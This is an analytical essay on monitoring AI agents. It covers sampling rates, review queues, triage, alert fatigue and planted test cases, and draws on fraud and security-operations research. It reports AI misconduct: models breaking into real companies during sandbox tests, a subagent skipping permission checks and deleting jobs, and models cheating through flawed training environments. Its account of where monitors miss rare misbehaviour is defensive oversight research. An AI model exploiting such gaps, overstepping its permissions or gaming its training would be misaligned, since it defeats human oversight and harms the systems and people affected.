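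A sample of calls is more likely to reveal a telling action if the monitor also reads the prompts, because agent software usually sends the earlier steps along with each new call. Suppose the telling action is the 630th of 1,000. The 370 calls after it then include that action in their prompts, and a 0.2% sample of calls has a 52% chance of containing at least one of them, compared with a 0.2% chance of containing the call that produced the action. However, the monitor has to detect one action in a very long record, and some software shortens the history as it grows, which may remove the action. The company also pays to read hundreds of earlier steps with each late call, and it may learn of the action long after the damage is done.

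Sampling whole trajectories preserves context. A call that deletes a folder may look alarming on its own, even if the user requested the deletion ten steps earlier. Whole trajectories also suit estimates of the base rate, because it is a share of trajectories. A sensible compromise is to sample individual calls and retrieve the full trajectory whenever a call looks suspicious.

### Habits and single events

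Sampling works best for misbehavior that recurs. If a model misbehaves in k trajectories and the company reads a share s of all trajectories, the chance of reading at least one bad trajectory is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If the company reads 0.2%, the model must misbehave in about 350 trajectories for an even chance of reading one of them, and in 1,500 for a 95% chance. The second number again comes from the rule of three, 3 divided by 0.002.

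In its April assessment, Anthropic expects that a model which attempted something dangerous would probably do so several times, so monitoring would likely produce evidence in time for the company to repair any reversible damage. Part of the argument is that if a model acts on each of many opportunities independently and with the same probability, the chance that it acts exactly once is at most about 37%. The model is therefore more likely than not to act either never or at least twice.

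Much of that majority consists of models that never act. At the rate where exactly one act is most likely, the chances are 37% for none, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. Of the models that act at all, 58% would do so only once, and at a tenth of that rate, 95% would. It is reasonable to assume repetition for a habit that many prompts trigger, but this calculation doesn't justify assuming it for rare acts.

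The company's 10 bad trajectories a day are rare in this sense. A random 0.2% sample of whole trajectories would contain one of them every 50 days on average.

### Sampling by stakes

A company can concentrate its computing power on high-stakes traffic, as it can with reviews. Suppose the stronger model can read a tenth of the company's traffic. If that tenth were chosen at random, the model would read an average of one of the 10 bad trajectories a day. If it read only the high-stakes tenth from the earlier example, it would read all five bad trajectories there. The company could also have it read a random 0.1% of the remaining traffic, or 9,000 trajectories a day, for less than 1% more computing.

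Sampling a little of the traffic that would otherwise go unread makes sense because the company doesn't know in advance how often each kind of traffic goes wrong or how much harm results. If it did, it could rank the kinds by the harm that each dollar of reading would prevent, read everything from the top of the list until the money ran out, and skip the rest. Sampling also makes sense for behavior that agents repeat, since the first example can lead investigators to the others.

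Raw counts from samples taken at different rates cannot be compared directly. One bad case in a 0.2% sample represents about 500 in the traffic, while ten in a 25% sample represent about 40. The best estimate is therefore that the first kind of traffic contains over twelve times as many bad cases, even though its sample contained a tenth as many. This estimate is very rough, because finding one case in a 0.2% sample is consistent with a total of about 13 to 2,800.

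The bigger danger is misjudging the stakes. In April, Anthropic's offline monitoring covered only a minority of agents in sandboxes, which are environments isolated from other systems, and left out most tests of new models. A sandbox lowers the stakes as long as it stays closed. In the four break-ins, the sandboxes were connected to the internet, so tests that should have been harmless gave models access to real companies. Anthropic has added real-time blocking and now asks outside partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test.

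Some traffic may not be in any sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started subagents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

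## Review capacity and the ranking of cases

An alarm budget of 500 a day doesn't specify when the alarms arrive. An alarm that comes in while every reviewer is busy has to wait, and the agent may still be running. Suppose the company has 10 reviewers on duty for 12.5 hours a day and a case takes 15 minutes on average. The team can then finish 40 cases an hour, or exactly 500 a day.

### How long an alarm waits

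The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the waiting times for such a system a century ago, for telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of alarms that arrive per hour, μ the number of cases one reviewer finishes per hour, c the number of reviewers, and a = λ/μ the average number of reviewers the alarms keep busy. The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new alarm finds all reviewers busy:

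C = X / (S + X)

X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

The mean wait before a reviewer opens the case is then

C / (cμ − λ)

With 36 alarms an hour, a is 9, X is about 9,609 and S about 4,760, so C is 0.67. The mean wait is 0.67/(40 − 36) hours, or 10 minutes. With 39 alarms an hour, C rises to 0.91 and the mean wait is 0.91/(40 − 39) hours, or 55 minutes.

| Alarms an hour | Alarms in 12.5 hours | Reviewers' time in use | Mean wait | Still unopened after 30 minutes |
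|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 400 | 80% | 3 minutes | under 1% |
| 36 | 450 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9% |
| 39 | 488 | 97.5% | 55 minutes | 55% |

An 8% increase in alarms, from 36 to 39 an hour, makes the wait more than five times as long. Reviewers can't save up idle time from quiet periods, so a busy half hour leaves a backlog that the team can only work off with its spare capacity, which is four cases an hour at 36 alarms and one at 39. At 40 alarms an hour there is no spare capacity, and the backlog tends to grow without limit.

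The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. At 39 alarms an hour, settling takes days of continuous work, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits. Waits are longer if handling times vary more than the formula assumes. If 95% of cases took 10 minutes and 5% took 110, the average handling time would still be 15 minutes, but the mean wait would be about one and a half times the formula's result.

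A company that sets its threshold to produce 500 flags a day is therefore aiming to use all of its review capacity. Aiming for 450 would lower the toy monitor's recall from 18.7% to 18.0%, a loss of about one bad trajectory every two weeks. That small loss is worth accepting because reviewers could then open most alarms within minutes.

Shift schedules affect the wait even more. Agents run at night, and if 450 alarms arrive evenly over 24 hours while all 10 reviewers work the same 12.5 hours, the mean wait is more than five hours. Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock would take slightly fewer total hours and cut the mean wait to about 40 minutes. Splitting a team also lengthens the wait. If the company divided its 10 daytime reviewers into two groups of five, each with its own 18 alarms an hour, the mean wait would rise from 10 minutes to 23, because one group would sometimes be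 idle while the other had a backlog.

### Bursts and near-identical alarms

Suppose 200 false flags arrive at once, on top of the usual 36 alarms an hour. The team can review 40 cases an hour, so clearing the backlog would take 50 working hours, or four days. If the usual rate were 39 alarms an hour, it would take 16 days.

Grouping avoids most of this. If the 200 alarms come from the same job and concern the same action, a reviewer can read five and apply the verdict to the rest, using little more than an hour of the team's spare capacity. This works only if the alarms have the same cause. If one of the 200 is bad for a different reason, a random sample of five has a 2.5% chance of including it. If 20 are bad, the company would have to read about 27 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It should therefore group alarms by their probable cause, such as the job, the tool and the action,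 and not just by similar wording, and it should reopen the whole group if a reviewer finds one bad case.

### Which alarm to read first

Reviewing urgent alarms first moves waiting time from those alarms to the others without changing the overall average. Suppose 39 alarms arrive an hour and wait an average of 55 minutes in a single queue. Reviewers then start taking urgent alarms first, without interrupting a case they have begun. If a tenth of the alarms are urgent, those wait 1.5 minutes on average and the others wait 61. If half are urgent, the urgent ones still wait under 3 minutes, but the others wait 107. If nine in ten are urgent, the urgent ones wait 11 minutes and the others wait more than seven hours. Priority classes stop working when staff label nearly everything urgent.

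It can be better to review a quicker case first even if it is less likely to be bad. Suppose one case has a 1% chance of being bad and another has a 0.5% chance, and a misbehaving agent would do $100,000 of damage an hour in either. Each hour of delay then costs $1,000 on average for the first and $500 for the second. But if the first takes an hour to review and the second takes 10 minutes, a reviewer can spend an hour on either one case like the first or six like the second, and those six together cost an average of $3,000 for each hour they wait. The cμ rule from queueing theory therefore multiplies each case's hourly cost of delay by the speed of review and puts the case with the highest product first.

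The company could also loosen its threshold to, say, 1,000 flags a day and have reviewers always take the most suspicious alarm waiting. No reviewer would be idle, and an alarm at the top of the list would wait only until somebody finished a case, which happens every minute and a half. About half the alarms would go unread, and the company would have to delete them at the end of each day to keep old cases from piling up. This is close to the top-500 list discussed earlier, but reviewers don't have to wait until midnight for the ranking.

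### Agents that act faster than reviewers

At 36 alarms an hour, the average alarm waits 10 minutes and takes another 15 to review, so its verdict comes 25 minutes after it arrives. An agent can delete a database or send out a file of passwords in seconds. Better staffing hardly helps with such actions, because even a reviewer who opened the case at once would be too late.

The company can instead pause the agent as soon as the monitor flags it and let a reviewer decide whether it continues. Agents then lose working time during the delay, but they can't do damage by continuing to work. With 450 alarms a day and a 25-minute pause for each, agents would lose about 190 hours a day, nearly all of it on harmless work. Only one trajectory in 22,000 would be paused, so most companies could probably accept the loss. At 39 alarms an hour, the loss would be about 570 hours a day. Pausing can also do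 harm, for example by leaving a data transfer half finished.

The effect of a deadline also depends on waiting times. OpenAI, for example, expects its teams to pause activity they haven't cleared within 30 minutes. In a queue with 39 alarms an hour, more than half would reach that limit before anyone had opened them. Teams would then pause agents because reviewers were busy, whatever the evidence. Alarms about agents that are still running should therefore go ahead of alarms about finished trajectories, unless a finished trajectory caused damage that can still be reversed or that other agents may be repeating.

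### A hundred cards a day

Credit card companies have long had to choose a fixed number of cases to investigate. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes one system for doing this. Simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. A model then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards. If the cardholder confirms a fraud, the company blocks the card.

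The researchers had data on more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The larger of their two data sets averaged about 185,000 transactions a day, about 440 of them fraudulent. They agreed with their industrial partner to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. As in grouping alarms, they counted cards rather than transactions, because an investigator who phones a cardholder reviews all the recent payments at once.

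Every day the model learned from two kinds of labels. The investigators' verdicts were available the same day, but only for the cards they had checked. For all other transactions, the company had to wait until a customer disputed the payment or enough time had passed to assume it was genuine. The main experiments set this delay at one week. The table gives results for the larger data set.

| What the model learned from | Share of the 100 checked cards with fraud | AUC |
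|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 37% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Immediate labels for every transaction, which no real company has | 30% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and late labels, mixed in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 25% | 0.94 |

The model with the highest AUC did not produce the best list of 100 cards. AUC measures how well a model ranks all transactions, most of which are too ordinary for an investigator to review. Investigators' verdicts come from the suspicious cases near the top of the ranking, so a model trained on them gets better at telling such cases apart. In the mixed model, 15 days of verdicts on 1,500 cards had little influence among roughly 1.5 million transactions with late labels.

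Late labels are also out of date, because customers and fraudsters change their habits. In a test with a 15-day delay, a model that was never updated found fraud on 23% of the cards checked, compared with 38% for the averaged pair of models.

On a day with few frauds, even a perfect list can have low precision. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators check 100, its precision is 50%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also divide the precision by the highest possible that day, so a list with 40 of the 50 fraudulent cards scores 0.8. The company with 10 bad trajectories and 500 reviews cannot exceed 2% precision. The toy monitor catches 1.9 bad trajectories a day, so its precision is only 0.4%, but that is 19% of the maximum.

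On the smaller data set, this adjusted score rose from 0.40 with 100 checks a day to 0.48 with 300. The researchers conclude that more verdicts make the model better and suggest using such figures to decide whether to hire investigators. But the two scores may not measure the same thing, because the adjusted score equals precision when fraudulent cards outnumber the checks and recall when the checks outnumber the fraudulent cards.

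### Learning only from investigated cases

The investigators' verdicts are seriously flawed as training data, because the previous model's scores determined which cases they saw. Suppose an agent monitor gives high scores to data theft and low ones to unwanted deletions. Investigators read the high-scoring trajectories and confirm some thefts. Nobody reads the deletions, and the company labels them harmless by default. The next monitor is trained on these labels, so it scores deletions even lower. This selection bias grows with every round of training.

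The standard correction weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so that rarely selected kinds of cases count for more. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a version of this on the model trained only on verdicts, the share of frauds among the alerted transactions fell from 73% to 68% on one data set and from 73% to 59% on the other. They argue that the most suspicious transactions are the most likely to be selected and so get the smallest weights, although a good list depends on exactly those transactions. The correction did work in a test where they picked transactions at random from those above €500.

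If reviewers read only the 500 top-ranked trajectories, weights also can't provide information about the rest, which had no chance of selection. Reading a few trajectories at random solves this problem because it gives every trajectory a known chance of selection. If the company reads 50 of its 10 million daily trajectories at random, each of the 50 represents 200,000.

But such a sample would contain a bad trajectory only about once in 55 years. Sampling heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. In the toy model, the 5,000 trajectories that rank right after the top 500 include about two bad ones a day. Reading a random 50 of these each day would find a bad trajectory about every seven weeks. Each of the 50 would get a weight of 100 in training. A smaller random sample from the rest would still be necessary, since a kind of misbehavior that the monitor doesn't recognize at all could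 be anywhere in the ranking.

Random reviews take time from cases that are more likely to be bad. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine when the only purpose is to improve the model. A company that wants random reviews may therefore have to mix them into the ordinary queue without marking them.

Cases that reviewers clear are also useful for training the monitor. Banks often train their money laundering models without the alerts that staff investigated but did not report to the authorities. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and found that leaving these alerts out can make the model worse. It also found that results depend on how the model uses ordinary transactions that nobody investigated. The same probably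 applies to agents, because the harmless trajectories that the old monitor wrongly flagged are the best examples of what the new one should not flag.

### Matching cases to reviewers

So far we have assumed that any reviewer can take any case. But one reviewer may know databases and another security testing, so choosing who reads what can increase the number of correct verdicts. Suppose reviewer A has a 95% chance of judging the first of two cases correctly and a 90% chance for the second, while reviewer B's chances are 90% and 60%. A is better at both but has time for only one, so B takes the other. Giving A the first case, where A is most accurate, yields 1.55 correct verdicts on average, while giving A the second yields 1.80.

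Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for whole batches of fraud alerts. Most of them work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. In their system, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, based on past cases that were each seen by only one analyst. A solver then assigns every alert in the batch to an analyst or to the classifier, minimizing the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity.

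They tested it on a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged either 5% or 15% of the legitimate applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. The researchers combined each flag rate with three assumptions about how bad a false positive is compared with a miss, and ran each of the six resulting scenarios 25 times.

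DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranged from 1% to 19%. DeCCaF was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. The sixth had the lower flag rate and gave false positives very little weight. The result there was inconclusive because the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right no better than random guessing.

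The analysts were simulated because there are few large data sets in which several people judge the same cases. The researchers created the analysts' errors by changing correct answers with a probability that depended on the details of the application, so the results show what DeCCaF can do if people err in this way. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a similar data set with 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios, including limits on how many cases each analyst can take.

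Such a system can be unfair to good analysts, because it may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then goes up. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide better training data.

An agent company would have trouble training the model of its reviewers. In the tests, each analyst had a record of about 2,900 alerts. At the lower flag rate, about one in nine was fraud, so each record included more than 300 frauds. If 10 reviewers share the company's 500 daily cases, each reads 2,900 in about two months, but only about 11 of those are bad. The company could learn from these records who clears harmless security tests quickly, but not who recognizes a theft. It could add planted cases with known answers, but these would replace some reviews of real cases.

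### Alerts about money laundering

Banks also have to look for money laundering, and most of their alerts turn up nothing they need to report. A 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covered 11 banks and credit unions. One of them, a community bank, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Of these, 60 led to an investigation and nine to a suspicious activity report, which is how US banks notify the authorities. That is about one report per 800 alerts. The bank spent about $4,100 per report, or only about $5 per alert, so its staff must have dismissed most alerts within minutes.

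This was one small bank, and the figure depends on where the counting starts. According to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, banks report 42% of their cases, but a "case" here is an alert that has already passed a first check for false positives. FinCEN estimates that deciding on a case takes 20 minutes and that documenting a decision not to report it takes 25 more.

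The 42% comes from a survey by the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), an industry group. BPI's *Getting to Effectiveness* also counts about 16 million alerts and more than 640,000 reports at the participating banks in 2017. That is a ratio of 4%, but FinCEN points out that the alerts concern only money laundering while the reports include fraud, so the share of alerts that led to a report may be lower. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The rest may still be useful, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. According to figures that GAO cites, law enforcement agencies had viewed at least 60% of all reports by the end of 2019.

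Some financial alerts are less likely to be false. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. Among live alerts, 61% from the bank's old rules were correct, compared with more than 89% from the new model. Searching for a specific activity with recognizable signs can produce far more precise alerts than searching for suspicious behavior in general.

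At the other extreme, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calculates the workload for a hypothetical volume of phone payments. A rule-based system would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per analyst, a bank would need nearly 30,000 analysts. No bank has that many, so its analysts would have to pick cases arbitrarily, and their choices would be biased. A machine-learning model set for high precision would raise about 255 alerts a day, which a team of 12 to 14 could review, but it would miss most of the laundering.

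### What carries over to agents

The methods for working with a fixed number of reviews apply well to agent monitoring. An agent company can judge its monitor by what the 500 top-ranked cases contain, group alarms that one review can settle, and train separately on recent review verdicts so that the larger volume of other data doesn't outweigh them.

Monitoring agents would produce far fewer confirmed cases than monitoring cards. A card company that checks 100 cards a day and finds fraud on 37% of them confirms about 550 fraudulent cards in 15 days. In the same time, the company with the agents would do five times as many reviews and find only about 28 bad trajectories, even if reviewers recognized every one. A model that learns mainly from reviewers' verdicts would have very few examples of misbehavior, and they would probably resemble each other.

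A card company also knows the amount of each payment, so it can rank fraud alerts by probability multiplied by loss. A trajectory in which an agent made up test results or copied a password has no comparable figure. Reviewers can sort such cases into rough grades of severity, but errors in the grades carry over into any ranking based on them.

The most important difference is that cardholders read their statements and complain about frauds that the model missed, even if weeks late. People also notice some agent misbehavior, such as a deleted database, but they may never notice a leaked file or an invented result. Late labels for agents would therefore be biased toward visible damage.

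In this respect agent monitoring is more like detecting money laundering, where a bank seldom learns whether a customer was guilty. Jullum and colleagues trained their model on cases the bank had reported, which reflect what its staff found suspicious. A monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts likewise learns to predict what reviewers will report. If reviewers routinely clear one kind of misbehavior by mistake, the next monitor will learn to ignore it.

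## Alert fatigue and reviewer accuracy

The calculations so far count a bad trajectory as caught once a reviewer opens it, but the reviewer still has to recognize it among hundreds of harmless ones. In the toy model, each of the company's 10 reviewers gets a bad one only about every five days. Alert fatigue, the loss of care and speed in people who review mostly false alarms, could make reviewers miss many of the bad trajectories the monitor flags. Since Axelsson warned of this, researchers have interviewed and tested security analysts, and psychologists have measured how often people miss rare things.

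### False alarms and benign triggers

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in SOCs and interviews with 21 from seven centers, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One respondent reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

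The interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, in which a rule matches what it should but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java is right every time, but many companies knowingly run outdated versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. This conclusion also rests on analysts' impressions, since nobody counted the two kinds.

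An authorized security test that sets off an agent monitor is a benign trigger. It uses a reviewer's time like any other false positive, but a better reading of the trajectory may not prevent it, because the fact that makes it harmless is often recorded elsewhere. Analysts at one center asked the networking team at the next desk about a flood of unusual network traffic, but the team knew nothing about it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. An analyst elsewhere learned to check customers' working hours after a puzzling silence on a Friday.

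The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and most of the centers belonged to security companies, so the results may not hold elsewhere. A 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. The two studies may disagree partly because of terminology, since an analyst who thinks a benign trigger shows the tool working properly won't call it a false positive.

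### What studies of working analysts have measured

In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and found little evidence from working security operations centers. They define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. For the decline in accuracy, which matters most here, they cite analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports rather than measurements. They also cite data from one large center where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The share of bad cases among the company's 500 alarms would be about 40 times as large.

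*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations center on six real cases from their own network. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. So in at least 44% of the answers, a correct decision came with a wrong or imprecise reason. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted good explanations.

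Six cases are too few to cause fatigue, so the study doesn't measure it. The results suggest that even rested analysts get about one alarm in six wrong. An analyst who is right for the wrong reason may also misjudge the next alarm that looks similar.

Surveys of burnout are less useful because a burnout rate doesn't measure how many attacks analysts miss. Srikumar and Nguyen repeat a common figure, that 71% of SOC professionals experience burnout, without naming the survey behind it. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports similar complaints from a survey by Vectra, which sells threat detection software and so benefits if analysts are unhappy with their current tools.

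### How often people miss rare targets

In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). The participants looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

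| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Their answers took less than three seconds on average. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a trajectory is less likely to make such slips, so the 30% miss rate may not apply. Fleck and Mitroff made the same point about radiologists, who usually take 30 to 90 seconds per X-ray. They cited a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy, but later experiments did find the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

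Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand much more evidence before reporting one, but they found no reliable loss in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The shift may be smaller than it appears, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

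In a simple model of such a shift, bad cases look on average 3 standard deviations more suspicious to a reviewer than harmless ones. A reviewer who reports every case above the midpoint between the two averages misses 7% of the bad cases and wrongly reports 7% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation increases misses to 31% and cuts false reports to 0.6%. The company then gets about 3 false reports a day instead of 33, but misses one more bad trajectory about every two days. If a catch prevents $1 million of harm, as in the earlier example, the company should much prefer the lower threshold.

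Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than bad trajectories appear among the company's alarms. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of trials in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

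The rarity of each kind of target therefore seems to matter, as well as the overall rarity of targets. If the company's bad trajectories were evenly divided among ten kinds of misbehavior, each kind would make up about 0.04% of the alarms. Reviewers might get good at spotting data theft and still overlook a kind of misbehavior they had never seen. But the players had much less at stake than a professional reviewer, and may have been less familiar with the rarest items.

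### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

The most direct evidence from AI development concerns training environments (the tasks on which a model practices and earns rewards) rather than deployed agents. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on defective environments as false positives. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each flagged environment. Misconfigurations and flaws that let a model cheat were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

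In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

Defects were common, so rarity probably doesn't explain why reviewers wrongly dismissed flags. The backlog is a more plausible cause, although Anthropic doesn't give one. Anthropic also plans to make its automated checks more precise, which suggests that some flags were false. Nobody outside the company can calculate the reviewers' error rate without knowing how many flags they dismissed.

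Wrongly dismissing an alert can also do more harm in training. A reviewer who clears a bad trajectory misses one incident, but if a reviewer clears a defective training environment, the model can learn habits there that it carries into all its later work. Anthropic suspects that such defects contributed to the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

### Whether a longer queue catches more

A company catches a bad trajectory only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer recognizes it:

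combined recall = monitor's recall × reviewers' recall

In the toy model, the monitor has 10% recall with 100 alarms a day and 19% with 500. If reviewers recognize 90% of the bad cases among the 100 alarms, the company catches 0.92 bad trajectories a day. With 500 alarms, it would catch 1.68 at the same accuracy, 1.31 if reviewers recognized 70%, and 0.93 if they recognized 50%. The company therefore catches fewer with 500 alarms only if the extra alarms reduce the share of bad cases that reviewers recognize from 90% to below about 50%.

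Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause such a large drop. Bad trajectories make up about 1% of the short queue and 0.4% of the long one. In Wolfe's experiment, detection fell by less, from 93% to 70%, even though the share of targets fell much further, from 50% to 1%. The results for ultra-rare items are more worrying, but with ten equally common kinds of misbehavior, each kind would be ultra-rare in both queues.

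Time could matter more, because the same 10 reviewers have 15 minutes per alarm with the long queue and 75 with the short one. Fifteen minutes may be enough to check whether a user asked for a deletion, but not to follow a run that lasted 30 hours. The company could use the long queue for simple cases and give complicated ones more time. It could also use planted cases with known answers to test reviewers' accuracy at both workloads before choosing.

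### Language models in triage

A language model can screen the alarms further before people read them. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, an agent recognized 97.1% of 475 true threats and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. At these rates, the company's monitor could raise about 1,900 alarms a day and people would still receive only 500. The toy monitor and the agent together would have about 28% recall, compared with 19% for the monitor alone. This estimate is optimistic because the false alarms a strict monitor raises are probably harder to reject than those in a benchmark, and because true threats made up 60% of the benchmark's cases.

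In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how an agent that triages suspected phishing emails affects the people who work with it. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. A second group got the emails sorted by the agent's verdicts and also saw the verdicts with short explanations. A third group got the sorted emails without knowing that an agent was involved.

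Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. About 83% of this gain came from skipping the emails the agent had judged harmless, and 17% came from its verdicts and explanations. The 6.5-fold figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the collection. With 80% precision and recall, and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain was 3.1-fold.

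Bono tested how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes by giving emails false verdicts and matching explanations. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. When it wrongly marked a harmless email as malicious, the two groups made about the same number of errors. Analysts apparently checked the agent's verdict when it flagged an email but relied on it when it cleared one.

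Bono concludes that people shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. This makes sense for daily work if the agent misses very little, but nobody would then catch what it does miss. A company that audits cleared trajectories should hide the monitor's verdict from the reviewers, because analysts who didn't see the agent's verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared.

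There is less evidence from daily operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting Microsoft's AI assistant was associated with a 30% reduction in the time to resolve incidents. This was not a randomized trial, and faster decisions aren't necessarily better. *REFINE* (2026), which proposes an alert triage system, cites a 2025 study in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts rather than to decide on them.

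### Planted cases

Adding known bad cases to the queue has some of the best experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing in extra displays that always contained the letter, and telling students afterward where it was, increased detection in the ordinary displays without adding false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

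The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When all the extra displays contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference. A company that plants only data thefts may therefore make its reviewers better at finding data theft and nothing else. It should vary the planted cases as widely as it can, but it can't plant a kind of misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

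Planting 20 cases among 500 alarms would raise the share of bad cases in the reviewers' queue from 0.4% to about 4%. The toy monitor's recall would fall only from 18.7% to 18.4%, because the planted cases would displace 20 real alarms. If reviewers normally recognize 70% of bad cases, they would catch more real ones overall once planting raised that rate to just over 71%.

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. So far, airports have used it mainly to train screeners and check their individual performance.

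The company should be careful with other kinds of feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because nearly every message confirms that "harmless" was the right answer. Falsely telling people they have missed targets can reduce the effect, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. But reviewers who discovered the deception would have little reason to trust real feedback.

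### Second readers and breaks

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people read each case reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

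Second readings also use up reviews. The table assumes that each reader recognizes 70% of bad cases and that two readers' errors are independent.

| Use of 500 reviews a day | Bad trajectories recognized a day |
|---|---|
| 500 alarms, one reader each | 1.31 |
| 250 alarms, two readers each | 1.32 |
| 400 alarms, with a second reader for the top 100 | 1.43 |

Reading every alarm twice gains almost nothing, because the monitor then has to drop half of its alarms. Having a second person read only the 100 highest-scoring alarms is more useful, and it catches more bad cases as long as a single reader recognizes less than about 86% of them. The gain shrinks if both readers make the same mistakes. As with audits, the second reader shouldn't know what the first one decided.

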